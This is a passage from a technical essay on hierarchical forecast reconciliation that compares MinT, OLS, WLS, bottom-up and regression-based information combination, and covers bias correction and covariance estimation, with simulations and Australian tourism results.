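where $\Psi$ comes from regressing past bottom-level errors on past discrepancies. With the firm's recorded variances, the slope for region A is 9/16, so a discrepancy of −10 lowers its forecast by 5.625. Nothing except the discrepancy can change a forecast. That is right if each base forecast already contains everything useful in the history of all the series, because the only thing left to learn is how to share out the discrepancy.

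The information combination method drops that assumption and regresses the past errors on all the base forecasts:

$$\tilde{b} = \hat{b} + \Phi'\hat{y}.$$

The forecaster regresses the actual values of each series on the base forecasts of all series. This is the same idea as empirical risk minimisation, except that it uses the models' fitted forecasts from the training period instead of forecasts for held-out periods. Suppose region A's sales tend to exceed their forecast whenever region B's forecast is high, because B's manager notices a change in demand first. The regression can capture this relationship even in months when the forecasts for A, B and their total already add up.

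The new forecasts add up without a separate step. The recorded total equals the sum of the regions in every past month, so the regression coefficients for the total equal the sums of the regions' coefficients. If one more unit in head office's forecast raises the new forecast for A by 0.4 and for B by 0.3, it raises the new total by 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this still holds with ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients toward zero, provided that every series has the same penalty. It also holds with a form of the lasso that drops a base forecast for all series or for none. The forecaster can add other predictors, such as a second set of forecasts, as long as every equation contains the same ones.

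### What the simulation shows

To separate the role of information from other sources of error, Nguyen and colleagues simulated two series that share a hidden factor:

$$f_t = 0.6 f_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{1,t}, \qquad y_{A,t} = 1 + 0.8 f_t + \varepsilon_{2,t}, \qquad y_{B,t} = 1 + 0.8 f_t + \varepsilon_{3,t}.$$

The total is their sum, and all the random terms are independent with a variance of 1. Each base forecast is the best possible one given the past of its own series, with the true parameters instead of estimates. The weights for MinT and for information combination are also the true ones. In a second version, the forecaster for B knows next period's value of the factor, as a finance ministry might know the schedule of government payments when it forecasts one component of GDP. The table gives the mean squared errors of the three series, added together, over 10,000 one-step forecasts:

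| What the forecasters know | Base | OLS | MinT | Information combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own series' past | 8.600 | 8.583 | 8.569 | 8.484 |
| B's forecaster also knows the next factor value | 7.776 | 7.508 | 4.343 | 3.952 |

All the gains in the first row are small because the base forecasts nearly add up already, which leaves little for a projection to correct. Geometrically, the OLS gain of 0.017 is a third of the average squared discrepancy, so the typical discrepancy is about 0.23, compared with a typical error of 2.2 for the total. MinT gains about a quarter as much as combining information does.

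In this design, information combination does as well as a forecaster with access to all the histories could, although Nguyen and colleagues say that even their own method falls short of that. The factor affects A and B equally, so the difference between the two series contains no information about it, and the total's history contains all the relevant information. The errors of a forecaster who uses all three histories sum to about 8.49, and information combination matches this by ignoring both regional forecasts and giving each region half of head office's forecast.

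In the second row, the lowest possible sum is 4, and information combination reaches it (the simulated 3.952 is slightly lower by chance). In theory, it puts zero weight on the other two forecasts. MinT cannot reach this minimum because it uses B's knowledge only through the discrepancy, where that knowledge is mixed with the errors of the other forecasts. Still, MinT gets about 90% of the improvement. When one forecaster knows much more than the others, the forecasts disagree a lot, and the disagreement contains most of the extra information.

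The simulation supports Nguyen and colleagues on the narrow point that forecasts can contain useful information that the discrepancy does not reveal. But the design favours pooling because it uses the true parameters, which removes estimation error, another reason forecasts disagree in real data. Averaging several noisy forecasts reduces estimation error even if they all rest on the same information.

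### When top-down forecasts are unbiased

The same design is a counterexample to the common claim that top-down forecasting can never give unbiased forecasts, even if the base forecasts are unbiased. Each region's expected value is exactly half the total's, whatever the forecaster knows about the factor. If the expected factor is 1, each region's expected value is 1.8 and the total's is 3.6. If it is −0.5, they are 0.6 and 1.2. Splitting an unbiased forecast of the total in half therefore gives an unbiased forecast for each region.

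The claim came from treating $SGS = S$ as a necessary condition, but it is necessary only if expected sales can take any value. In the simulation, the two regions' expected sales are always equal. An equal split correctly leaves (1.8, 1.8) unchanged. It would wrongly change (2.4, 1.2) to (1.8, 1.8), but (2.4, 1.2) never occurs as an expected value.

If the expected bottom-level values are always combinations of a few patterns, the columns of a matrix $A$, it is enough that $SGSA = SA$.

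The exception for top-down forecasting with fixed shares is fragile. If the constant for region B were 2 instead of 1, region A's expected share of the total would be 33% with an expected factor of 0 and 39% with an expected factor of 1, so no fixed split would be unbiased in both cases. The warning against top-down forecasts is sound advice for most sales data, but it does not hold in every case. In the simulated case, the equal split is the most accurate forecast possible from past data, and MinT cannot reproduce it because it is limited to projections.

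### Tourism by level and horizon

Nguyen and colleagues then used monthly data on Australian tourism from 1998 to 2019. Their hierarchy has 112 series: the country, 7 states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions. They started with 120 months of history, moved forward one month at a time, and forecast 1 to 12 months ahead. Each series had its own ARIMA or exponential smoothing model.

The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts, averaged over the 12 horizons. Negative numbers are improvements. Information combination here is the ridge version with an intercept and without rescaling the series.

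| Base model and level | Bottom-up | OLS | WLS | MinT, shrunk matrix | Information combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, Australia | +59.1% | +0.7% | +28.2% | +16.1% | −6.3% |
| ARIMA, states | +22.5% | −4.5% | +5.9% | +0.4% | −11.5% |
| ARIMA, zones | +4.0% | −6.8% | −4.2% | −7.2% | −15.1% |
| ARIMA, regions | 0 | −4.8% | −4.0% | −5.7% | −14.1% |
| Exponential smoothing, Australia | +34.4% | −0.4% | +15.7% | +10.4% | −7.0% |
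| Exponential smoothing, states | +13.6% | −0.2% | +4.9% | +2.3% | −6.6% |
| Exponential smoothing, zones | +2.5% | −3.5% | −2.2% | −3.2% | −7.5% |
| Exponential smoothing, regions | 0 | −2.9% | −2.6% | −3.2% | −7.1% |

Information combination is the only method in the table that improved forecasts at every level with both base models. Adding up does little for accuracy by itself. For example, the bottom-up method makes forecasts add up exactly without pooling any information, and it made the national forecasts much worse.

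The pattern is steady across horizons:

| Level and method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, Australia: MinT | +13.9% | +20.2% | +12.7% | +24.0% | +16.5% |
| ARIMA, Australia: information combination | −3.2% | −1.1% | −9.4% | −5.7% | −4.7% |
| ARIMA, regions: MinT | −4.7% | −5.9% | −5.9% | −6.0% | −5.0% |
| ARIMA, regions: information combination | −14.1% | −15.1% | −14.8% | −14.9% | −11.1% |
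| Exponential smoothing, Australia: MinT | +12.9% | +6.9% | +8.7% | +12.1% | +12.5% |
| Exponential smoothing, Australia: information combination | −4.1% | −4.2% | −7.7% | −9.4% | −8.1% |
| Exponential smoothing, regions: MinT | −2.4% | −2.4% | −2.9% | −3.4% | −3.9% |
| Exponential smoothing, regions: information combination | −7.0% | −5.9% | −6.9% | −7.5% | −7.6% |

The penalty is essential because, without it, the regression has 112 predictors for each series and, at first, little more than 120 months of data. The unpenalized regression multiplied the average squared error by more than 4 with ARIMA and by nearly 29 with exponential smoothing. MinT's regression is easier to estimate because it has only 35 predictors, the discrepancies for the series above the bottom level. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that MinT itself might work better if forecasters shrank this smaller regression instead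 of the full error covariance matrix.

The choice of penalty also matters. With ARIMA, the error of the national forecast fell by 6.3% in the ridge version shown here but rose by 6.4% in a lasso version that rescaled all the series. With exponential smoothing, every version improved the national forecast, and some lasso versions beat ridge. A forecaster who had to pick a version in advance could have done worse than the tables suggest.

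### Separating the two sources of gain

The tourism results show that a penalised regression on all the forecasts can beat projections, but they don't show that pooling caused the gain. The regression also corrects each forecast for its own past mistakes, such as overreacting to last month's figure, and its penalty pulls every forecast toward the historical average. Both would help even if the other 111 forecasts contained no useful information.

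The results provide some evidence for this alternative. Before the regression, the ARIMA forecasts were about 6% worse than the exponential smoothing forecasts on average over all series. They also gained more from the regression (9.9% against 7.0%), as one would expect if part of the gain came from repairing a poor model. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that with ARIMA, ridge beat the lasso, which dropped many of the forecasts, and they infer that each forecast carries a small signal about all the others. They also found that the amount of shrinkage seemed to matter more than the number of forecasts kept, which weakens that inference.

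An experiment on combining several models comes closer to separating the sources. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, forecast the 23 Australian electricity series with three different models and then combined the models, enforced the rule, or did both. The mean absolute errors over 1 to 7 days ahead, relative to a plain average of the three models, were:

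| | Forecasts do not add up | Forecasts add up |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1.0331 | 1.0235 |
| Plain average of three models | 1.0000 | 0.9930 |
| Weights and rule optimised together | – | 0.9843 |

Reconciling the best model reduced its error by 0.9%, and averaging three models without making the forecasts add up reduced it by 3.2%. Doing both reduced it by 3.9%, or by 4.7% with optimised weights. Averaging models reduced error more than three times as much as reconciling one. However, reconciliation also pools information, since MinT combines the forecasts of different series.

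In their simulations of a seven-series hierarchy, reconciliation helped less as more forecasters were pooled. In the simplest setting, with 100 past errors per forecaster, reconciling the plain average reduced its error by 5.4% with 4 forecasters, 2.1% with 10 and 1.0% with 20. The forecasters' errors were independent, so a larger average comes closer to the true expectation, which already adds up.

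In theory, the gain comes from adding up if the forecaster uses unbiased methods, and from pooling information if the forecaster uses regressions. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo show that the best unbiased combination has two steps. It first combines all the forecasts without the adding-up rule, and then projects the result onto the forecasts that add up. With only one forecast per series, the first step changes nothing, because without the rule a forecast for B is not an unbiased forecast for anything else. The whole gain then comes from the second step, where the rule lets the forecaster turn head office's 100 and B's 50 into a forecast for A. A regression doesn't need the rule, because it can use past records to estimate how B's forecast helps to predict A. Its results add up as a by-product.

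A direct test could compare three adjustments of the same base forecasts:

1. Regress each series on its own base forecast alone. Any gain comes from correcting that forecast.
2. Regress each series on all the base forecasts, with a separate penalty for each series, so that the results need not add up. The gain over the previous step comes from pooling.
3. Project those results onto the nearest set that adds up. Any further gain comes from the rule.

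Repeating the test with base models that all use the past of every series would show how much of the gain depends on differences in information. Any gain from pooling that remained would have to come from averaging out estimation errors.

Bertani and colleagues' tourism experiment with models at every level came close to this last condition, and MinT still tended to improve the point forecasts. But a filter selected different inputs for each series, so their forecasts did not all use the same information either.

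## Why a gain overall can hide a loss at one level

An overall gain in accuracy can hide a loss in an individual series. Wickramasuriya forecast Australian tourism one month ahead, for the whole country and for four purposes of travel. OLS lowered the mean squared error over the five series by 0.5% but raised it by 21.3% for the purpose labelled "other".

Whether a series gains or loses accuracy depends on how far the adjustment moves its forecast and how much of the discrepancy comes from that forecast's own errors.

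### The variance at each series

Let $e$ stand for the errors of the two-region firm's base forecasts. Because the actual sales add up, the discrepancy $d$ consists entirely of forecast errors:

$$d = \hat{y}_{\text{Total}} - \hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B = e_A + e_B - e_{\text{Total}}.$$

Any projection lowers the total by some share $k_{\text{Total}}$ of the discrepancy and raises the regions by shares $k_A$ and $k_B$, and the three shares sum to one. The total's new error is $e_{\text{Total}} + k_{\text{Total}}\,d$, and region A's is $e_A - k_A\,d$. For every series $i$, the error variance changes from $w_i$ to

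$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i - 2k_i c_i + k_i^2 V.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the discrepancy, and $c_i$ is the covariance between the series' own error and the discrepancy, with the sign reversed for the total. If the errors are uncorrelated, $c_i$ is $w_i$. The term $2k_i c_i$ is the gain from removing part of the series' own error. The term $k_i^2 V$ is the loss that arises because the discrepancy also contains the other forecasts' errors, and the adjustment adds some of them to the series' forecast.

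The variance is smallest when $k_i = c_i/V$, which is the share that MinT uses. It is then

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i - \frac{c_i^2}{V}.$$

The subtracted term is a square divided by a variance, so it can't be negative. MinT therefore doesn't increase the error variance of any series, provided that it uses the true $W$ and the forecasts are unbiased. With other methods, moving a forecast by more than its best share loses part of the gain, and moving it by more than twice that share makes it less accurate than before.

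With many adding-up rules, the subtracted term has the same form. The covariance matrix of the errors after MinT is

$$\tilde{W} = W - WU(U'WU)^{-1}U'W,$$

where $U'WU$ is the covariance matrix of the discrepancies. Each series' variance falls by the part that a regression on all the discrepancies would explain. A series gains nothing only if its errors are uncorrelated with every discrepancy.

In the earlier example where OLS made the total less accurate, the forecast errors are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for head office and 9 for each region. The discrepancy has variance 19, so the best split assigns 1/19 (5.3%) of it to the total and 9/19 (47.4%) to each region. OLS assigns a third to each of the three. This raises the total's error variance from 1 to $1 - 2/3 + 19/9 = 2.44$ and lowers each region's from 9 to $9 - 6 + 19/9 = 5.11$.

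| | Total | Each region | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 1.00 | 9.00 | 19.00 |
| Bottom-up | 18.00 | 9.00 | 36.00 |
| OLS | 2.44 | 5.11 | 12.67 |
| MinT | 0.95 | 4.74 | 10.42 |

OLS cuts the sum of the error variances by a third but more than doubles the error variance of the total. It gives head office's forecast more than six times the best share of the adjustment and gives the regions' forecasts slightly too little. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for the total extends 2.0 units either side of the base forecast, 3.1 either side of the OLS forecast and 1.9 either side of the MinT forecast.

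When the errors are uncorrelated, the largest possible percentage gain for each series equals its best share, which is 5.3% for the total and 47.4% for each region. These maximum gains sum to 100%, so an accurate forecast among inaccurate ones can improve only a little but can get much worse.

The guarantee for MinT also holds only on average. If head office's forecast is exactly right one month, any change makes it worse. With normally distributed errors, MinT makes the total's forecast worse in 46% of months and each region's in 36%, while OLS makes the total's forecast worse in 65%. A manager who compares forecasts month by month will therefore see many losses even when the method is the best available.

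#### A total that already has all the information

WLS avoids the error that OLS makes here, but it can fail in another way. Suppose again that each region's sales swing unpredictably with a variance of 20, and that its forecast also misses the expected value by an independent amount with a variance of 3. This time head office predicts the expected total exactly, so its errors come only from the swings. The error variances are 40 for the total and 23 for each region.

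As before, the swings cancel out of the discrepancy, which now comes entirely from the two regional misses and has a variance of 6. Head office's errors are uncorrelated with the discrepancy, so ideally the total would absorb none of it. WLS ignores correlations and splits the discrepancy in proportion to the variances, so the total absorbs 40/86, or 47%, of it. This raises the total's variance from 40 to 41.3 and lowers each region's to 21.8. MinT leaves the total's variance at 40 and lowers each region's to 21.5. The sum of the variances falls from 86 to 84.9 with WLS, even though the total becomes less accurate, and to 83 with MinT.

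### Hidden losses in simulated and real data

Wickramasuriya's tourism test started with 120 months of history, removed the seasonal pattern and moved forward one month at a time until late 2019. The table shows the percentage change in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts. The last row shows a regression on all the base forecasts without the unbiasedness condition, similar to empirical risk minimisation.

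| | Australia | Holiday | Friends and relatives | Business | Other | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −9.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6.0 |
| OLS | −2.5 | +2.9 | +3.9 | −0.9 | +21.3 | −0.5 |
| WLS | −6.5 | +3.4 | +2.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −3.1 |
| MinT, sample matrix | −5.2 | +1.3 | +6.1 | −1.1 | +3.4 | −2.4 |
| MinT, shrunk matrix | −6.3 | +2.6 | +3.5 | −0.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Regression on all forecasts | −10.0 | −0.5 | +1.7 | −4.2 | +6.7 | −6.4 |

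Every method lowered the overall error, but only bottom-up did so without making the forecast for any series worse. The last column mostly reflects the national forecast. Bottom-up changed only that forecast, and its 9.6% gain there produced a 6.0% gain overall, so the national series must account for about 63% of the squared error. A 21.3% loss on a small series therefore has little effect on the overall figure.

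Equal weights probably caused that loss. With five series, OLS moves each forecast by a fifth of the discrepancy, which is far too much for a series whose errors are small. WLS, which takes the size of the errors into account, reduced the loss to 0.4%. The same thing happened when Wickramasuriya split the national total by state instead. OLS lowered the overall error by 0.4% but raised it by 12.5% for Tasmania and by more than 5% for South Australia and the Northern Territory. With WLS, no state's error changed by more than 0.4%.

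MinT with the sample matrix improved the forecasts for all five series, by 1.2% to 4.6%, on the past data that Wickramasuriya used to estimate the matrix. The theorem applies there because the estimate is exactly right for those errors. In the following months, the forecasts for three of the five series got worse.

In large hierarchies the loss often falls on the middle. Wickramasuriya also simulated 36 bottom series in six groups of six, with positively correlated errors and 500 past observations, which is ample for estimating $W$:

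| | Total | Six groups | Bottom level | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −23.5 | +22.4 | 0 | −7.4 |
| OLS | −9.6 | +9.1 | −3.4 | −3.7 |
| WLS | −29.4 | +7.3 | −4.5 | −15.5 |
| MinT, shrunk matrix | −35.0 | −1.3 | −16.8 | −23.0 |

WLS reduced the overall error by 15.5% but made the six group forecasts 7.3% worse. The likely cause is that WLS ignores correlations between forecast errors, since a lack of data doesn't explain the loss. Only MinT improved the forecasts at all three levels, and its gain for the groups was small.

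In a retail test in *The Nixtlaverse*, LightGBM's forecast of the total was badly biased. Replacing the higher-level forecasts with sums of the bottom-level ones repaired the total but raised the error (MASE) for departments from 1.149 to 5.694. This bottom-up method changes only the higher-level forecasts, so it helps when they caused nearly all of the discrepancy but harms any that were already good. Reconciliation with weights based on the error variances improved every level that the paper reports.

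### How bias spreads

Bias moves through the same shares. If $\delta_i$ is the average error of series $i$, the average discrepancy is $D = \delta_A + \delta_B - \delta_{\text{Total}}$, and after the adjustment

$$\tilde{\delta}_{\text{Total}} = \delta_{\text{Total}} + k_{\text{Total}}D, \qquad \tilde{\delta}_A = \delta_A - k_A D, \qquad \tilde{\delta}_B = \delta_B - k_B D.$$

Suppose region A's forecasts are 6 too low on average, giving a mean error of +6, and the other two forecasts are unbiased. Then $D = 6$, and OLS leaves an average error of +2 on the total, +4 on region A and −2 on region B. The sum of the squared biases falls from 36 to 24, but the forecasts for the total and region B, which were unbiased, are now biased.

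The adjusted biases also add up, since 4 − 2 = 2. The average discrepancy is now zero, so the published forecasts show no sign of a problem.

MinT spreads the bias according to the variances. With 1, 9 and 9, it leaves +0.32 on the total, +3.16 on region A and −2.84 on region B. Region B's forecasts are as variable as region A's, so MinT gives both the same share of the blame. The table combines squared bias and variance into the mean squared error:

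| | Total | Region A | Region B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 1.00 | 45.00 | 9.00 | 55.00 |
| OLS | 6.44 | 21.11 | 9.11 | 36.67 |
| MinT, weights from variances | 1.05 | 14.71 | 12.81 | 28.57 |
| MinT, weights from mean squared errors | 0.98 | 8.18 | 7.53 | 16.69 |
| Bias removed, then MinT | 0.95 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 10.42 |

MinT with the true variances nearly halves the overall error, but it makes region B's forecasts 42% less accurate and the total's 5% less accurate. These losses come from bias, and MinT's guarantee covers only variance.

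A forecaster can restore the guarantee by putting average squared errors into $W$ instead of variances. Region A's entry is then 9 + 36 = 45, so region A absorbs 45/55 of the discrepancy and no series gets worse. This is easy to do, since the forecaster just squares past errors without first subtracting their mean. But it treats the bias as noise, and removing the bias first would leave region A with an average squared error of 4.74 instead of 8.18.

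### Correcting the bias before reconciling

The simplest correction adds the average past error to each new forecast. It removes the squared bias but adds some variance, because the average comes from a limited number of errors. With $n$ independent past errors, the added variance is $w_i/n$, so the correction pays if

$$\delta_i^2 > \frac{w_i}{n}.$$

Region A's forecast has a bias of 6 and a variance of 9, so one past month would be enough for the correction to help. If the bias were 1, the firm would need more than nine months. Head office's forecast is unbiased, so correcting it can only add noise.

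If the firm corrects bias by adding average errors and keeps the reconciliation weights fixed, it gets the same result whether it corrects the forecasts before reconciling them or reconciles first and then adds the average error of the reconciled forecasts. This is because the projection of an average is the average of the projections. Correcting first lets the firm estimate $W$ from errors without the bias, which gives better weights. It also shows which forecast caused the bias.

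The order does matter for corrections by medians or ratios, which *Improving the forecasting performance of temporal hierarchies* (2019) tested on 2,045 monthly series from the M and M3 forecasting competitions. Each series had a hierarchy over time, with forecasts for months, two-month periods, quarters, four-month periods, half-years and years. The additive correction added the median past error to each forecast, and the multiplicative one multiplied the forecast by the median ratio of actual value to forecast. Reconciliation then used structural weights.

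The table shows the MASE, with the additive correction. The bias column is the absolute value of the average error over the forecast window, relative to the series' past average, and covers all six levels:

| | Annual | Quarterly | Monthly | All levels | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 1.005 | 0.983 | 0.928 | 0.982 | 0.107 |
| Exponential smoothing, reconciled | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.951 | 0.100 |
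| Exponential smoothing, corrected and reconciled | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.895 | 0.934 | 0.098 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 1.025 | 1.009 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 0.114 |
| ARIMA, reconciled | 0.970 | 0.962 | 0.908 | 0.957 | 0.105 |
| ARIMA, corrected and reconciled | 0.958 | 0.954 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.103 |

Correcting first lowered the error at all six levels, by 0.6% to 2.5%. The gain was largest for the annual forecasts, as one would expect, because a steady monthly bias adds up over the year. The multiplicative correction did almost as well.

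The correction reduced the bias itself by less than 2%, perhaps partly because the measure picks up luck as well as bias. The correction also used errors from the same history the models were fitted to, where a model's average error is usually small. Errors from held-out periods would probably show more bias. Still, the result supports correcting first, since the correction took almost no computing time and did no harm at any level.

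Correcting the bias still helps even after averaging two models. In the same study, averaging exponential smoothing and ARIMA improved accuracy by 1.98%, correcting the bias improved it by 1.34%, and doing both improved it by 3.24%, nearly the sum of the two gains.

A constant correction misses biases that change over the year. If the quarterly model fails to find a seasonal pattern, its flat forecasts pull the monthly ones toward a flat line. December's forecast is then too low every year and July's too high, but the average error is zero. The study's remedy was to reconcile a seasonal series only if at least half of its aggregated levels were also seasonal, and otherwise to add up the monthly forecasts. The rule kept 150 series out of the reconciliation and improved average accuracy by 0.54%, which was not statistically significant.

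Wickramasuriya reports that in the tourism test by Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, reconciliation could offset part of the harm from using the wrong form of correction. Correcting the forecasts before reconciling them also worked better in that test.

#### Estimating the bias during the adjustment

Eckert, Hyndman and Panagiotelis (2021), in *Forecasting Swiss Exports Using Bayesian Forecast Reconciliation*, estimate forecast biases during reconciliation instead of in a separate step. They use 13,118 series of Swiss goods exports, grouped by destination and product category. Their Bayesian method lets a forecaster use prior judgement to give chosen forecasts more weight, and it can rule out negative forecasts. They report strong evidence that reconciliation improved accuracy as well as making the forecasts add up.

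The prior judgement matters because discrepancies alone cannot show which forecasts are biased. An average discrepancy of 6 could come from region A's forecast being 6 too low, the total's being 6 too high, or all three being off by 2. Biases that add up across the hierarchy cause no discrepancy, for example when every forecast is 10% too high. A forecaster with a long record of errors for each series can find the bias from that record and correct it first. Joint estimation is more attractive when the records are short, as they often are for a single product exported to a single country, and when there is reason to trust some forecasts more than others.

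### Uncertainty in the adjustment itself

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows the shares $k_i$, but in practice they are estimated from data. Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes (2021), in *Stochastic coherency in forecast reconciliation*, argue that the usual definition of coherency ignores the resulting uncertainty, and propose treating coherency as stochastic (subject to random variation). They trace how uncertainty about the models passes into the estimate of $W$, then the reconciliation weights, and finally the reconciled forecasts.

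Using the true share $k_i$ reduces a series' error variance by $k_i^2 V$. If the estimated share $\hat{k}_i$ is right on average but varies from one set of past data to another, this variation adds $\text{Var}(\hat{k}_i)\,V$ to the error variance. The series therefore gains on average only if the standard deviation of its estimated share is smaller than the true share.

An accurate forecast is the most likely to fail this condition, because its share is small. If the error variance is 1 for the total and 9 for each of two regions, and the weights come from the sample covariance matrix of past errors, MinT needs about 20 months of records to improve the total's forecast but only about four to improve the regions' forecasts. With 12 months of records, it raises the total's variance from 1 to 1.04 and lowers each region's from 9 to 5.21. The sum of the three variances still falls from 19 to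 11.5.

Pritularga and colleagues studied accident and emergency admissions at a British hospital. Reconciliation made the forecasts more accurate on average but made their errors more variable. They suggest that some users may prefer errors that vary less. Slightly better forecasts on other days do not help a ward on a day when it is short of nurses.

Correcting bias first would not solve this problem. It makes the average errors smaller but leaves the variation in the weights, and the correction is itself an uncertain estimate. A firm with short records should therefore correct only the large biases and use simple weights.

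*Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats the reconciliation weights as the parameters of a linear model, which gives them standard errors like those in an ordinary regression. A forecaster could then see which weights are too uncertain to use and either hold the corresponding forecasts fixed or choose simpler weights.

The paper also proves that reconciliation brings the forecasts closer to the actual values at all levels of the hierarchy. This seems to contradict the example in which OLS raised the total's variance from 1 to 2.44. Both can be true only if the distance between forecasts and actual values is measured with weights that match the errors.

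Its proof splits the variation in the base forecasts into parts, as in an analysis of variance, and uses them to estimate the error covariance matrix. A steady bias would distort this estimate, which is a reason to correct bias before estimating anything else. If region A's forecasts are 6 too low, the average squared discrepancy is 19 + 36 = 55 instead of 19, and a forecaster who treats all of it as noise will think the variance is nearly three times as large as it is.

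### What the size of a discrepancy reveals

The formula for MinT's error variance contains the variance of the discrepancy but not the discrepancy itself, so a month in which head office and the regions disagree by 10 gets the same prediction interval as one in which they agree exactly. This is correct if the errors are normally distributed and $W$ is right.

But a large discrepancy is evidence that one of these assumptions is wrong. With a variance of 19, a discrepancy of 10 or more either way should occur in about 2% of months. If it occurs every few months, either the assumed error variances are too low or some forecast is biased. Over 12 months, the average discrepancy of unbiased forecasts would usually be within 2.5 of zero, so an average of 6 almost certainly indicates a bias. The firm should then check each series' own errors to find the source of the bias before adjusting anything.

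When sales are small whole numbers, the discrepancy can directly change the uncertainty. *Properties of the reconciled distributions for Gaussian and count forecasts* (2023) points out that projecting forecast distributions does not work for counts, because it turns whole numbers into fractions. An alternative is to keep only the combinations of outcomes that add up and rescale their probabilities.

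Suppose a store sells a product in cases of 10, and sells either one case or none each day. The store's own forecast gives a 10% probability of selling a case. The forecast implied by the total minus the other stores gives 90%. Each distribution has a variance of 9. If the two forecasts are independent, the combined probabilities of a sale and of no sale are proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, so a sale has a probability of 50% and the variance rises to 25. If both forecasts had given 10%, the combined probability of a sale would be 1.2% and the variance would fall to 1.2.

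The higher variance is reasonable when two good sources contradict each other. But if one of them is biased, for example because the total still includes a store that has closed, the firm ends up with an unnecessarily wide distribution. Removing the closed store from the total first would bring the two forecasts back into agreement.

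## When error estimates or base forecasts are unreliable

MinT's guarantee for every series depends on the true error covariance matrix $W$, which a firm can only estimate. A hierarchy of $n$ series has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct variances and covariances, or 6,328 for the 112 tourism series. Ten years of monthly errors give 13,440 values, about two for each unknown.

### Small samples and long horizons

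Some hierarchies have much shorter records. The semiconductor market has 110 product series, some with as little as 24 months of data when forecasting starts, and its covariance matrix has 6,105 distinct entries. Even if the forecast errors were all independent, about 300 of the 5,995 estimated correlations would be above 0.4 or below −0.4 by chance, and MinT would adjust the forecasts as though those correlations were real. Also, when there are fewer past periods than series, some weighted combination of the errors is zero in every recorded period. The sample covariance matrix gives that combination zero variance, as if its forecasts were always perfect, and has no inverse.

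Shrinkage reduces the noise by pulling the correlations toward zero by a fraction $\alpha$. The usual formula, which Schäfer and Strimmer published in 2005, sets $\alpha$ from the data:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \widehat{\text{Var}}(r_{ij})}{\sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the estimated correlation between the errors of series $i$ and $j$, and the numerator measures how uncertain these estimates are. With a hundred past errors, $\alpha$ is about 0.05 if every true correlation is 0.5, and about 0.5 if every true correlation is 0.1. The same fraction applies to every pair, so shrinkage weakens a real correlation between two neighbouring shops as much as an accidental one. Forecasters have also tried shrinking toward two simple matrices at once. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues,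 2025) reports that this brings little improvement or takes a lot of computing time.

They also point out that there is no standard way to estimate $W$ for horizons beyond one step. Most forecasters assume that every entry in the one-step matrix grows by the same factor, which cancels out of the weights. Suppose the two-region firm's error variances one month ahead are 4 for the total, 9 for region A and 3 for region B. If A's sales drift, its error variance could grow by 9 every month while the other two stay constant. Twelve months ahead, A's variance would be 108, and A should absorb 94% of the discrepancy. The one-step weights would still assign 25% of it to the total, which would raise the total's error variance from 4 to 9.2.

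A forecaster can instead estimate a separate matrix from past errors at each horizon, but these errors overlap. Two 12-month-ahead forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of unforeseen events, so a hundred such errors contain far less information than a hundred independent ones. Prediction intervals also require the forecaster to choose a growth factor, because their width depends on it.

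### One family at a time

In *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024), Steinmeister and Pauly reduce the number of unknowns by applying MinT to one parent and its children at a time. For the firm with four stores, with the same base forecasts and error variances as before and no correlations, the first pass goes as follows:

1. Reconciling the total with the regions gives 102.5, 54.4 and 48.1, the WLS result for the two-region firm.
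2. Region A's stores, with forecasts of 38 and 26, add up to 64. Reconciling them with the region's 54.4 gives 60.2 for the region and 35.4 and 24.7 for the stores.
3. Region B's stores, with forecasts of 30 and 16, add up to 46. Reconciling them with the region's 48.1 gives 47.2 for the region and 30.9 and 16.3 for the stores.

The regions now add up to 107.4 instead of 102.5, so the passes continue until the forecasts stop changing. They settle at 104.6 for the total and 58.3 and 46.3 for the regions, the same values WLS gives when it adjusts all seven series at once. The two methods always agree if the errors are uncorrelated, because each step then makes the smallest weighted change that satisfies one adding-up rule, and repeating these steps leads to the smallest weighted change that satisfies all of them. They can differ when errors are correlated, because the iterative method uses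 correlations within a family but ignores the rest, such as those between stores in different regions.

In a hierarchy with three children per parent and six levels below the total, the full matrix has 597,871 distinct entries. The 364 families, each made up of a parent and its three children, need only 10 entries apiece, or 3,640. Each family can also use every period for which all its members have data. In one simulation, only 15 periods had data for every series, but 90 had data for the total and its two children. The method isn't faster, however, because it usually needs several dozen to several hundred passes.

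Steinmeister and Pauly tested it on simulated hierarchies with histories of 15 to 60 periods, and 30 to 90 periods for the largest one. The table shows the average change in root mean squared error relative to the base forecasts, in percent:

| Simulation | Base model | WLS | MinT, shrunk matrix | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 series, correlated errors | Exponential smoothing | −5.6 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
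| 15 series, correlated errors | ARIMA | −8.2 | −9.1 | −9.9 |
| 15 series, strong seasonality | Exponential smoothing | −1.9 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| 15 series, strong seasonality | ARIMA | −8.6 | −20.7 | −15.6 |
| 511 series | Exponential smoothing | −3.0 | +0.7 | −3.6 |
| 511 series | ARIMA | −3.4 | +2.2 | −4.2 |

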